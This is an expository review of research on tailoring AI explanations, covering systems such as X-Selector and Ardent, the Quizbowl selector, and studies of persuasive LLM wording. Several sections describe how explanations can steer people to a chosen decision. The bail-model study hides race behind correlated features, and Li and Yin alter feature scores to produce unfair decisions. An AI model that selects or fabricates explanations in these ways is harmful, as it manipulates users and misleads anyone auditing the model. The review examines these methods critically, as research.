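Nobody knows at the time whether the AI is wrong, so a system has to weigh both possibilities. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, and let *R* and *W* be the shares of right and wrong predictions that people accept with a given explanation. With two possible answers,

expected agreement = *p* · *R* + (1 − *p*) · *W*

expected success = *p* · *R* + (1 − *p*) · (1 − *W*).

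The classifier wrongly labels the invented popcorn review negative. Suppose the interface can colour either just the words that support this label ("hated" and "dull") or those words and "wonderful". Suppose also that the classifier is right 75% of the time, and that people have responded to these two kinds of explanation in the past as follows.

| | Supporting words only | Words on both sides |
|---|---|---|
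| Right predictions accepted | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 80% | 40% |
| Expected agreement | 91.25% | 77.5% |
| Expected success | 76.25% | 82.5% |

A system that maximises agreement would show only "hated" and "dull", and about 80% of users would accept the wrong label. A system that maximises success would also show "wonderful", and about 40% would accept it.

The result depends on how often the classifier is right. If it were right more than about 89% of the time, the system that maximises success would also show only the supporting words, because losing five points on the many right predictions would outweigh gaining 40 points on the few wrong ones. Maximising success therefore doesn't always mean catching more errors, so a designer who considers missed errors especially harmful has to give them extra weight. *Adjust for Trust* suggests doing this when, for example, a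 company that makes an assistant for clinicians worries more about over-reliance than about doctors ignoring good advice.

A sign that a particular prediction is doubtful, such as low confidence, also helps. It lowers *p* for that case and makes the explanation with words on both sides more attractive.

### Learning from quiz scores

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, built a system that maximises success in Quizbowl, a trivia game. Each question has four or five clues, ordered from obscure to easy and shown one word at a time. Players can interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer, but get only one attempt. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five.

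Each player had the help of a guesser, a model based on BERT that updated its answer after every four words. Its best guess was always on the screen. At the start of each question, a program called the selector decided which of these to add:

- the guesser's five most likely answers, with its confidence in each
- four similar examples from its training data, as evidence
- highlights on the words of the question that most influenced the guess
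- highlights on the same words in the evidence
- an "autopilot", which turned the guess red to recommend answering when its confidence score was more than 0.05 ahead of the next best guess.

The list of likely answers and the autopilot could each be on or off. The evidence and the two sets of highlights allowed only five combinations, because others make no sense, such as highlighting evidence that isn't on the screen. This gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations, including one with no explanation. Unlike Lai and colleagues' filter, which selects words by relevance, the selector switches whole types of explanation on and off.

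Feng and Boyd-Graber used a score called expected wins, which rewards both accuracy and speed. It weights each correct answer by how much of the question the player had seen. The weights come from past games and reflect the chance of beating an opponent to the answer. A correct answer halfway through the question is worth 0.3, and one at the end is worth 0.05.

The selector's decision model predicts this score for each combination of explanations. Four of its inputs describe the player: their accuracy, how early they usually answer, their average expected wins, and how far that average falls below what perfectly timed answers would have earned. Other inputs describe the question, the guesser's confidence and how it has changed, and the amount of highlighting.

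At first the selector knows nothing about how a new player will respond. It has to try unfamiliar combinations to learn about them, but every poor choice costs the player points. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Feng and Boyd-Graber used an algorithm called LinUCB, which in its standard form works like this:

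1. Describe each combination by a list of numbers *z*, made up of the inputs above.
2. Predict the player's score as *θ* · *z*, where *θ* is a list of weights learned from earlier questions.
3. Add a bonus for uncertainty, *α*√(*z*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*z*). The matrix *A* accumulates the inputs from past questions, so the bonus shrinks as similar situations come up. The constant *α* controls how much the algorithm experiments.
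4. Show the combination with the highest total.
5. After the question, update *A* and recalculate *θ* to fit all the scores so far.

For example, the selector would choose a less familiar combination with a predicted score of 0.17 and a bonus of 0.08 over a familiar one with a predicted score of 0.20 and a bonus of 0.02. If the less familiar combination performed badly, its predicted score would fall and the selector would return to the familiar one.

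### The Quizbowl trials

Feng and Boyd-Graber tested the selector on two groups. Twenty crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each answered 60 questions alone. Twenty experienced players from trivia forums competed against one another on 144 new questions.

Some players had the selector. Others saw every explanation, a random combination of them for each question, or only the autopilot. Some crowdworkers saw the guess without any explanation. Feng and Boyd-Graber also calculated how the guesser would have scored if it had played alone and followed the autopilot.

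In both groups, players with the selector scored higher than the other players. Among the experts, they also beat the guesser playing alone, and their lead over players who saw every explanation grew as the game went on. Crowdworkers with the selector roughly matched the guesser and did only slightly better than those who saw every explanation.

The samples are very small. If the players were divided evenly, each condition had about four crowdworkers or five experts, so one unusually good player could noticeably raise a condition's average. Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests.

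The selector learned to leave some explanations out. By the end of the experts' game, it most often chose highlights on the question, then evidence, then the list of likely answers. This order matches their order of effectiveness in an earlier study by the same researchers. The selector took about 60 questions to settle on it, and before that favoured the list of likely answers, perhaps because players found the list easiest to understand. The crowdworkers' game ended after 60 questions, which may be one reason the selector helped them less.

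The selector arrived at a known general ranking, so it is unclear how much the players benefited from personalisation. A fixed display with only the best types of explanation might have worked just as well, but the trials didn't include one, or a selector trained on someone else's answers.

The results also don't show whether players caught more of the guesser's mistakes. Expected wins combines accuracy with speed. Players who answer halfway through a question and are right half the time average 0.15 per question, three times as much as players who wait until the end and are always right. The selector could therefore raise scores by encouraging people to accept guesses earlier, including some wrong ones. Feng and Boyd-Graber note that players who saw only the autopilot scored below the guesser playing alone, so they weren't following it blindly. But this also means that they lost points by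 ignoring its suggestions.

### X-Selector and the hidden target

*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) presents X-Selector, a system that chooses the explanations it predicts will bring the user's decision closest to the one the AI suggests.

They tested it in a simulated stock market. Participants received three million virtual yen and traded the shares of one Japanese company over 60 simulated days. Each day they looked at a price chart and entered an order. They then saw an AI's forecast with some explanations and could change the order before it went through.

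The AI forecast whether the average price over the next five trading days would be more than 2% higher, more than 2% lower, or in between. Each outcome had a map of the parts of the chart that supported it and two sentences giving reasons for it. GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images, wrote the sentences. X-Selector could show or hide each of the three maps and six sentences, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations a day.

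Another program turned the forecast into a target order. The researchers had trained this program on past share prices to make as much money as possible. Let *d*ᵤ be the user's order and *d*ₐ the target order, both measured as amounts of stock. X-Selector chooses the combination

*x̂* = argminₓ |E[*d*ᵤ | *c*, *x*] − E[*d*ₐ | *c*]|.

The first term is the decision model's prediction of the user's average order after seeing the explanations *x*. Suppose the target is to buy 500 shares. If the model predicts that the user will buy 100 after seeing all nine explanations and 400 after seeing only two, X-Selector will show those two. Profit affects the choice only through the target, so if the target is a bad order, X-Selector still picks the explanations it predicts will bring the user closest to it.

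The decision model was trained on data from participants in an earlier experiment and 99 other people who saw random selections of explanations. Its predictions were not very accurate. Their correlation with what people did averaged 0.429, so they accounted for less than a fifth of the variation.

Fukuchi and Yamada ran the simulation on two periods of the company's share price. The AI's forecasts were right 75.0% of the time in the first period and 33.3% in the second, which is no better than chance with three outcomes. Thirty-nine people completed the first and 35 the second. The researchers compared these participants with people from the earlier experiment, who had seen either all nine explanations or only those for the outcome the AI rated most likely.

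When the AI was accurate, participants' orders followed the target more closely with X-Selector, and they generally made more money than either comparison group. They trailed the group shown explanations for the most likely outcome until day 16, when the price fell sharply. X-Selector then showed explanations for both a fall and a steady price, which the researchers think may have persuaded people to sell more.

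When the AI was no better than chance, X-Selector didn't bring people closer to the target or improve their results. Its users did about as well as people who saw explanations only for the outcome the AI rated most likely, and worse than those who saw all nine explanations. Seeing arguments for all three outcomes may have helped people when the AI's top prediction was so often wrong.

The comparison has weaknesses in both periods. The people who used X-Selector and the comparison groups took part in separate experiments, so random assignment did not make the groups alike. Each period also covers only one sequence of prices, so a strategy can do well by luck.

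### The defence from libertarian paternalism

Fukuchi and Yamada base their design on libertarian paternalism, the idea of steering people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose differently, and cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They didn't display the target order, to protect users' autonomy. They also see the low-accuracy result as partly positive, because participants may have noticed that the AI was unreliable and decided for themselves whether to follow it.

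The results don't show that participants resisted the guidance, though they may have. The decision model may instead have been bad at predicting what would influence people in that period, in which case there was little effective guidance to resist. Even if people did resist, it didn't help them. The correlation between how closely they followed the target and how much money they ended up with was only 0.048, and Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that disregarding the AI's guidance does not guarantee better results.

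The low-accuracy case is also a problem for the paternalist part of the defence. Steering people is supposed to benefit them because the designer knows which option is better, but an AI whose forecasts are no better than chance gives the designer no such knowledge. Users can still choose differently, but the system has selected their information to lead them to the target and has hidden some of the arguments for choosing otherwise. Hiding the target makes this worse, because users who see only a chart and two encouraging sentences may not realise that the system is recommending they buy 500 shares, and so may not consider whether that is sensible.

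Fukuchi and Yamada suggest weakening the guidance and presenting explanations more neutrally when the AI is less accurate. This would help if the system could detect when its accuracy had fallen. In a real market, it would detect the drop only afterwards, when people might already have lost money.

*Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024), a follow-up analysis, looked at a similar system in which a robot emphasised some explanations with its voice, arm and lights. It divided 51 participants into four groups by how they had traded. Sixteen followed the target closely and made the most money. Ten traded cautiously and came second. Fourteen followed the target too slowly to avoid sudden falls in price, and 11 tended to go against it, especially in the first half.

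The groups show that the robot didn't force everyone into the same decisions. They are weak evidence on whether it helped, because the analysis sorted people by their trades and the target happened to be profitable, so those who traded most like the target were bound to do well. Fukuchi and Yamada propose stronger guidance for people who react slowly and weaker guidance for those who do the opposite. They also say that testing whether users can avoid the AI's failures would require a less reliable AI.

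### Ardent: learning which explanations convince someone

*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) presents Ardent, a system for experts who make important decisions with an AI's help. The expert first gives their own answer and then sees the AI's. If they are unconvinced, they can ask for explanations one at a time, in an order Ardent chooses, until they are ready to give a final answer.

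It assumes that people update their beliefs in proportion to how well each explanation fits each possible answer. If *b*ₜ[*a*] is the person's confidence in answer *a* before the explanation *e*, then

*b*ₜ₊₁[*a*] ∝ *b*ₜ[*a*] · *q*[*e*, *x*, *a*],

where *x* is now the case and *q* measures how strongly the explanation supports the answer in that person's eyes. (The published formula also multiplies by the explanation's position in the sequence, which makes no difference once the confidences add up to 100%.) Suppose someone is 60% sure that a blurry photograph shows a cat and 40% sure that it shows a frog. If an explanation has a *q* of 3 for "frog" and 1 for "cat", the new confidences are in the ratio 1.2 to 0.6, and the person is now 67% sure that it's a frog. Ardent also assumes that people choose each final answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it.

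The values of *q* differ between people, and Ardent has to estimate them from each person's final answers alone. It keeps a large collection of weighted guesses about these values. For every new case, it draws one guess at random, favouring those with higher weights, and first shows the explanation that would be most convincing for the AI's answer if that guess were correct. Once the person has decided, Ardent gives more weight to the guesses under which that decision was likely. The random draws lead it to try a variety of explanations early on, and its choices become more consistent as a few similar guesses gain most of the weight.

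Ardent's stated objective is to maximise how often people end up choosing the AI's answer. Chan and colleagues recognise that this is not the same as helping people. They write that an ideal system would work out whether the person or the AI was right and encourage the person to ignore the AI when it was wrong, but they consider this very difficult. Instead, they restrict Ardent to established explanation methods, which they expect to make a nonsensical prediction look nonsensical whatever order Ardent shows the explanations in.

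Learning from agreement is also practical because a system can see immediately whether someone has followed its advice, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan. The Quizbowl selector could learn from success because every question had a known answer.

Chan and colleagues first tested Ardent on simulated doctors. With patients who needed treatment, the doctors guessed at random and the AI was right 90% of the time. The doctors' accuracy rose from 75% with random explanations to 95% as Ardent learned which explanation convinced them. With the other patients, the AI guessed at random, but the researchers had programmed the doctors to ignore all explanations. The only explanation that could change a doctor's mind favoured the correct treatment. The simulation therefore left out the main danger of maximising agreement, that a convincing explanation may lead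 someone to abandon a correct answer.

In the human study, 32 volunteers classified 70 small, blurry photographs into ten categories. The researchers chose many of the photographs because people or AI models often misclassify them. Participants could see up to five explanations, including similar training images and maps of important pixels. One group saw them in Ardent's order and another in random order. A third group saw only the type they had picked as their favourite at the start.

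| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 50.0% |
| People before seeing the AI's answer | 72.5% |
| With favourite explanation | 75.7% |
| With explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| With explanations in Ardent's order | 83.4% |

Chan and colleagues report that the differences are significant (p < 0.01). Participants with Ardent also looked at 31.4% fewer explanations. The favourite explanation did no better than a random order, which suggests that people are not good at predicting which explanations will help them.

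This is better evidence for Ardent than its objective would suggest. The AI was wrong about half the photographs, so people who simply agreed with it more often would have become less accurate. Participants seem to have followed it mainly when it was right, as Chan and colleagues hoped.

However, the paper reports only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether Ardent reduced over-reliance. To reach 83.4% overall, participants must have classified at least 66.8% of the photographs correctly when the AI was wrong, even if they made no mistakes when it was right. So they accepted at most 33.2% of the wrong predictions. The same calculation gives a limit of 47.8% for explanations in random order. The true figures could be anywhere below these limits, so over-reliance could have been higher with Ardent than without it. Each group also had only about 11 people, so the study would need repeating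 even if it had reported over-reliance directly.

### Systems from 2025 and 2026

At least two more recent projects use a model of the user to adapt explanations and report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. A simple model gave recommendations, which were right 76% of the time for incomes and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short comment on how each feature, such as education, might have led to the recommendation.

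Showing all the comments at once, or one at a time in random order, did not significantly improve people's decisions. Li and colleagues then trained a decision model on how people had responded to the comments, and used it to select comments that would maximize the chance of a correct decision. In a new experiment, participants who saw the selected comments made significantly more accurate decisions, relied less on wrong recommendations, and saw fewer comments than people who saw the comments in other ways.

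The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to explain how each feature could support the recommendation, so people became better at rejecting wrong recommendations without reading arguments against them. Perhaps some of the supporting arguments were weak enough to raise doubts. The comments were GPT-4's justifications, and the researchers don't claim that these reflect the simple model's reasoning. The study therefore supports choosing explanations to maximise success, but doesn't show that this works when choosing among the model's real reasons.

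*Adjust for Trust* uses a simple rule instead of a learned decision model. After each case, users rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If their trust is below 5, the AI adds an explanation supporting its next answer. If it is above 8, the AI adds reasons why the answer might be wrong. The rule is based on data in which doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% for doctors with lower trust.

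The researchers tested both parts of the rule with a small language model, Llama 3.1, on science questions. They counted only cases where the user had initially disagreed with the AI. When trust was high, the share of the AI's wrong answers that users switched to fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When trust was low, the share of its correct answers that users rejected fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Each group had only 30 people. In a separate experiment with a simulated AI that overstated its confidence, highly trusting users performed worse when they always saw the counterarguments than when they never did.

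The rule depends on people rating their trust after every case, which would be tiresome in ordinary use. The researchers tried five ways of estimating this from users' past decisions and the AI's past performance, but none could reliably detect when trust was high or low.

Other systems adapt the kind of help rather than the explanation. Modiste, introduced in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), uses a bandit algorithm to learn whether a particular person does better with, for example, a language model's prediction or expert consensus. *Adjust for Trust* criticises this approach for assuming that people's responses to each kind of help stay the same, when their trust changes as they use it. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) chooses between four types of assistance,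 partly according to how much a person enjoys thinking hard. It aims to improve people's learning as well as their immediate accuracy, whereas maximising agreement would give no weight to learning.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a system that switches between two AI models, one meant to build the user's trust and the other to correct the user's mistakes. The paper reports that people were up to 9% more accurate with this combination than with a standard AI, even though each of the two models was less accurate than the standard one. This figure measures overall accuracy, not how many of the AI's errors people caught.

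Decision models also have to account for how people interpret what they aren't shown. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies this mathematically for systems that highlight facts about a case without making a prediction. Suppose a hiring tool shows a manager three facts about an applicant and leaves out their exam results. A naive manager assumes that the results are about what one would expect from the other facts, while a sophisticated manager realises that the tool would probably have shown the results if they were exceptional, and concludes that they are unremarkable.

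Guo and Spiess prove that the best selection for sophisticated people can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and recommend designing for naive users. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten features separately for each home reduced the modelled user's errors by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. It also worked better than showing all 43 features, because some of the extra information misled the modelled user more than it helped. These results assume that the designer and the user have the same goal. Guo and Spiess note that a designer with a different goal could deceive people without misstating any facts, by leaving out the most relevant ones.

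## When tailoring an explanation becomes persuasion

Persuasion here means choosing or altering an explanation to lead the user to a decision set in advance. In X-Selector that decision was the target order, and in Ardent it was the AI's answer. Lai and colleagues' relevance filter is not persuasion in this sense, because it selects words without regard to whether the user will accept the classifier's label.

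This definition includes intention, as does the one that *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* takes from communication research. The latter adds that persuasion is not coercive and usually works through language. Explanations can also mislead people when nobody intends it. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) reports Herman's warning that people tend to rate simple descriptions as more interpretable. Researchers who rely on such ratings may therefore build persuasive systems when they meant to build transparent ones.

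Some researchers define persuasion more broadly. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) calls an explanation strategy persuasive if it sacrifices some accuracy about the model, often to suit the user's preferences or knowledge. By that definition, every selective explanation is persuasive. The broader definition is a useful reminder that tailoring makes explanations less accurate, but it doesn't distinguish filters that help people judge from those that steer them.

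One way to tell tailoring from persuasion is to change only the decision the designer wants, keeping the model, case and user the same. If the explanation changes, the designer is using it to persuade. X-Selector would show different sentences if its target changed from buying 500 shares to selling them. The relevance filter would show the same words, since it has no setting for the desired decision. This test requires access to the system, because a user who sees only one explanation has nothing to compare it with. It also misses persuasion that happens earlier, such as when a developer picks a panel whose judgments suit the developer.

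A system can persuade people for their own good, so the definition doesn't settle whether persuasion is wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the person giving an explanation may want to persuade while the person receiving it wants something else, such as to check the model's reasoning. It concludes that trying to make AI explanations plausible is an ethical issue.

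### Lying, simplifying and helpful emphasis

People can persuade without lying by choosing which true statements to make. Suppose a lender's model uses race, and the lender tells a rejected applicant that the model tends to turn down people from her zip code. This is true, but the lender expects her to conclude, wrongly, that her zip code was the reason.

Simplifying an explanation means leaving things out so that the reader can take in the rest. A designer who limits an explanation to ten words because people tire of longer lists is simplifying. Another designer might try limits of five, ten and fifteen words and keep ten because people accept the classifier's label most often at that limit. The two displays would be identical, but the second designer chose the limit to persuade people to accept the label.

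Helpful emphasis draws users' attention to something and leaves the judgment to them. In the invented popcorn review, an interface might outline "wonderful" because the classifier is unsure of its negative label and the word is evidence against that label. Doing this for every doubtful label gives users a reason to look again. The emphasis becomes persuasion if the designer has already decided that users should reject doubtful labels and picks whichever outline gets most of them to do so, even if rejecting those labels is usually right.

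### Misleading explanations of a bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) used people's views of relevance to gain their trust in a model they would otherwise have rejected. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The data covered about 32,000 defendants in several US states between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each.

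Lakkaraju and Bastani divide features into three groups. Users expect the model to use desired features, think it must not use prohibited ones, and don't mind either way about ambivalent ones. The researchers assume that people will trust a model if its explanation has high fidelity, includes the desired features and leaves out the prohibited ones.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation, used as a model on its own, makes the same prediction as the model it explains. Unlike faithfulness, it measures only whether the predictions match, whatever the reasons behind them. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity while using features the model ignores, provided they are correlated with features the model uses.

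Suppose a model labels every defendant of one race risky and everyone else safe. Of 1,000 defendants, 500 belong to that race, and 490 of them rent their homes. Of the other 500, 490 own theirs. The explanation "renters are risky" matches the model for 980 defendants, a fidelity of 98%, and doesn't mention race. To discover the problem, someone would have to change a renter's race in the data and see the prediction change.

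Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation can even have perfect fidelity. In their proof, a prohibited feature always has the same value as a desired one. The model uses the prohibited feature, the explanation uses the desired one, and they never disagree. When the correlation is weaker, the following limit applies:

L(*E*₊, *B*) ≤ L(*E*, *B*) + 2*ε*ᵣ + *ε*ₐ.

L is the share of cases in which two models disagree. *B* is the model to be explained, *E* is its best ordinary explanation, and *E*₊ is an explanation that contains the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. The term *ε*ᵣ is how often *B* disagrees with the best substitute model that meets the same conditions, and *ε*ₐ is the extra disagreement from requiring the substitute's explanation to meet those conditions too. If the three quantities on the right are 1%, 1% and 0.5%, the misleading explanation disagrees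 with *B* in at most 3.5% of cases. Checking fidelity therefore offers little protection when other features can stand in for race.

### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani first surveyed 47 law students. All had at least some familiarity with the bail process, and 16 said they knew it in depth. The students marked which of 37 features a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

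The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two most desired features. Its predictions were correct for 83.28% of unseen defendants. They made it from readable if-then rules so they could show some participants the model itself and find out whether people trusted it.

The explanations were also sets of if-then rules, and each described the whole model rather than one prediction. A search program chose readable rules with high fidelity. To produce a misleading explanation, the researchers kept prohibited features out of the rules and rewarded the program for every desired feature it included, whether or not the model used it.

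Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main test. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, chosen at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both pairs of features | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
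| Explanation with neither pair | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired pair | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that people who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its actual rules. The difference is too large to dismiss as chance, but the ratio is uncertain because each group had only about ten people. The 9.1% of people who trusted the model after seeing its actual rules were probably one person out of eleven. If one more person in that group had trusted it, the ratio would have been about five.

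Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the difference in trust. Adding the desired features to an explanation without race and gender raised trust from 70% to 88%, but one or two participants could account for that increase. Adding them when race and gender were visible didn't help. Participants' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared.

The researchers had warned all participants that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but most of those who saw no mention of race still trusted a model that used it. The study measured only trust in the model as a whole, so it doesn't show whether such explanations would also make people accept more wrong predictions about individual defendants.

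### How this differs from a relevance filter

The bail explanations and the film-review filter start from almost the same information, as the table shows.

| Step | Film-review filter with a panel | Misleading bail explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people | Which highlighted words matter? | Which features should a model use or leave out? |
| Combine the answers | Majority vote on each word | Most votes for and against |
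| Set the aim | Make the explanation easier to use | Win trust in a model designed to be untrustworthy |
| Treat rejected features | Grey them out | Exclude them |
| Treat desired features | Keep them if LIME highlighted them | Add them even if the model ignores them |

The first important difference is how the researchers used people's objections. The law students who voted against race objected to using it to make decisions. Lakkaraju and Bastani used those votes to choose what the explanation should omit, so they first hid what the students objected to most. Given the same votes, an honest explanation would have listed race first.

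The second difference is that the bail explanation replaces the features it omits with others that reproduce the model's predictions. Its rules look complete and account for nearly every case, so readers can't see that anything is missing. When the film-review filter rejects "this", nothing takes its place, and the word stays visible in grey, so readers can still see that the classifier used it.

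A filter that hides rejected features falls between the two. It adds no false reasons, but it can conceal a forbidden one, such as race in the loan model. The designer's good intentions are therefore not enough to make the display safe.

### Changing feature scores to change decisions

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) altered explanations of individual predictions, like those LIME produces, by changing the scores that show users how much each feature mattered.

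They trained a decision model that took in the details of a case, the AI's recommendation and the scores. They then searched for scores that would make a desired decision more likely, requiring only that the scores still support the AI's recommendation on balance.

The search began from random scores and never had access to the AI model. The finished explanation therefore matched the AI's recommendation but gave no information about why the AI had made it. Presenting such scores as the AI's reasons is making a false claim, which goes further than persuading people by selecting true reasons. A designer who could only show or hide real LIME scores would have less room to steer people, and these results don't show how much selection alone would influence them.

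Li and Yin didn't need much data to train the decision models. They used 42 to 80 people per task, each of whom judged 15 cases. The models predicted people's decisions correctly 65% to 79% of the time.

The researchers then recruited 1,189 people for four tasks. Some saw LIME explanations, some saw those of another common method called SHAP, and the rest saw altered scores. Everyone working on the same case saw the same AI recommendation.

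In one version, Li and Yin tried to make decisions unfair by steering people towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women, and that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the text tasks, they steered people towards calling Democratic-leaning texts biased and Republican-leaning ones unbiased, and towards calling texts toxic if they targeted white people but not if they targeted black people.

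They measured unfairness by comparing the two groups' error rates. In the reoffending task, for example, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they don't. A gap between the false positive rates for black and white defendants means this mistake is more common for one group.

In the other version, Li and Yin aimed for accuracy. They used a separate method to combine people's unaided answers with the AI's recommendations, then steered participants towards the combined answer, which was generally better than either alone.

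| Task | AI accuracy | Effect when the aim was unfairness | Effect when the aim was accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 76% | Larger gap in false positives | More accurate decisions |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 62% | Larger gap in false positives | More accurate decisions |
| Is this text biased? | 79% | Larger gap in false negatives | More accurate decisions |
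| Is this text toxic? | 86% | Larger gap in false positives, but only borderline (p < 0.1) | No significant change |

People shown ordinary explanations already got more than 80% of the toxicity cases right, which may be why the altered scores did not improve accuracy.

Participants' ratings of the altered and real explanations did not differ significantly, whichever aim Li and Yin had. This was true of how transparent, useful and understandable people found the explanations, how well the explanations matched their own reasoning, and how much they trusted the AI. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. This is a reasonable inference, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so those who saw altered ones had no real ones to compare them with. Similar ratings also don't show that people would fail to spot an altered explanation if told to look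 for one.

Steering people towards accurate answers is still persuasion, because the system chooses the answer first and then builds an explanation to lead the user to it. This helps the user when the combined answer is right, but when it is wrong, the explanation pushes them towards a mistake that they can't use it to detect.

In Lai and colleagues' study, people's agreement with the AI on the random reviews fell when explanations were matched to their own reasons, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong predictions. Li and Yin nevertheless mention the study as evidence that such matching can increase agreement. Relevance can help someone persuade, as the bail study shows, but it didn't make people more compliant in this experiment.

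### Wording and personal framing

Two experiments from 2026 tested how the way language models present their advice can influence decisions. In the first, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May), OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. The researchers asked it to write a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation for each prediction.

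The researchers divided 320 people into eight groups of 40. Each group did one of the two tasks and saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with one style of explanation. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Compared with the prediction alone, only the neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI. The increase was borderline for persuasive explanations (p < 0.09) and tapered off for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

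An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw its prediction alone, and 31% were with neutral explanations. The share fell to 22.5% with persuasive explanations and 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones, though the differences were not significant. Participants also took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive explanations.

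This study provides evidence about wording but little evidence about selecting reasons. The instructions varied only the style, although GPT-4o wrote each version from scratch and may have mentioned different facts. All the explanations supported the AI's actual prediction, and the researchers did not test deceptive ones.

The second experiment, by Rahman and colleagues in September, varied the style and content of the argument separately. In their stock-ranking task, GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, argued for a ranking assigned in advance. For half the participants, it matched its style to their personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. For half, it connected its arguments to their values and to personal circumstances such as their job, income and household. Participants therefore fell into four groups of 60, which received one kind of personalisation, the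 other, both or neither.

| Personalisation | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Circumstances and values | 35.0% | 59.2% |

Tailoring the style of the arguments made no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Tailoring them to people's circumstances and values roughly doubled the odds that people would move further towards the AI's ranking (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). It didn't measurably affect how likely they said they were to invest in the AI's first choice compared with its last. Even with neither kind of personalisation, 26.7% of people changed their ranking, so the argument itself accounted for much of the AI's influence.

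This result is closer to selecting reasons. The AI used a participant's strongest value and occupation to decide which criterion to put first, much as a relevance filter decides which features stand out. However, every group could see the same company facts, and the AI used about the same share of them in each, so it left no evidence out. The researchers had also assigned the AI's ranking, so it had no reasons of its own to select from. The experiment suggests that emphasising what somebody cares about can change a decision, but it doesn't test the effect of hiding a model's reasons.

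Participants noticed the tailoring. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how much the AI had adapted its advice to their situation rose from 3.39 to 5.57, and their sense of being influenced rose from 4.46 to 5.20. But they didn't rate the advice as significantly more correct or the AI as more trustworthy. In an exploratory comparison, people with less investment experience reported feeling more influenced than experienced investors did (5.14 versus 4.29).

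People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's also moved furthest towards it, even though they thought its advice was less likely to be right. They moved further partly because they had more room to move. Still, doubting the advice did not reliably stop people from following it.

### The defence of selection

Lai and colleagues answer the charge of deception by arguing that selection keeps users from being overloaded and should leave them in control. Their experiments offer limited support for either point.

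Selection with a panel did not significantly reduce mental demand or the time people took, so the claim about overload remains unproven. Participants in the panel experiment could not choose which words turned grey, and the interface Lai and colleagues describe has no button to restore the colours.

The fall in over-reliance is a stronger defence. A filter designed to win acceptance would probably make people agree with the classifier more often, especially when it was wrong. The panel's filter had the opposite effect on the random reviews. But this result comes from one filter and one task, and a developer could use the same technique with a less representative panel.

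The bail study also limits what the defenders can claim from people's preferences, because an explanation can meet all of those preferences and still conceal what the user most needs to know. The law students got an easy-to-read explanation that included the features they had asked for and left out the ones they objected to, and most of them were satisfied with the model it described.

### Keeping omitted reasons within reach

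One safeguard is to let users open the full explanation with a single click. *Explaining Explanations* recommends a similar principle, that explanations should allow a tradeoff between ease of understanding and completeness. The film-review filter could easily offer this option because it has the original LIME highlights.

The closest test is by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who let six law students who had not taken part in the main test explore several explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six (16.7%) trusted the model, compared with 9.1% of people who saw its actual rules and 88% of those who saw the misleading explanation.

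Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the researchers did not assign them at random alongside the other groups. These participants also had a tool that could answer a question about race directly. An ordinary user would first have to suspect a problem and think of the question. No study covered here measured how often users of a selective explanation would open the omitted reasons, or whether this would help them catch errors.

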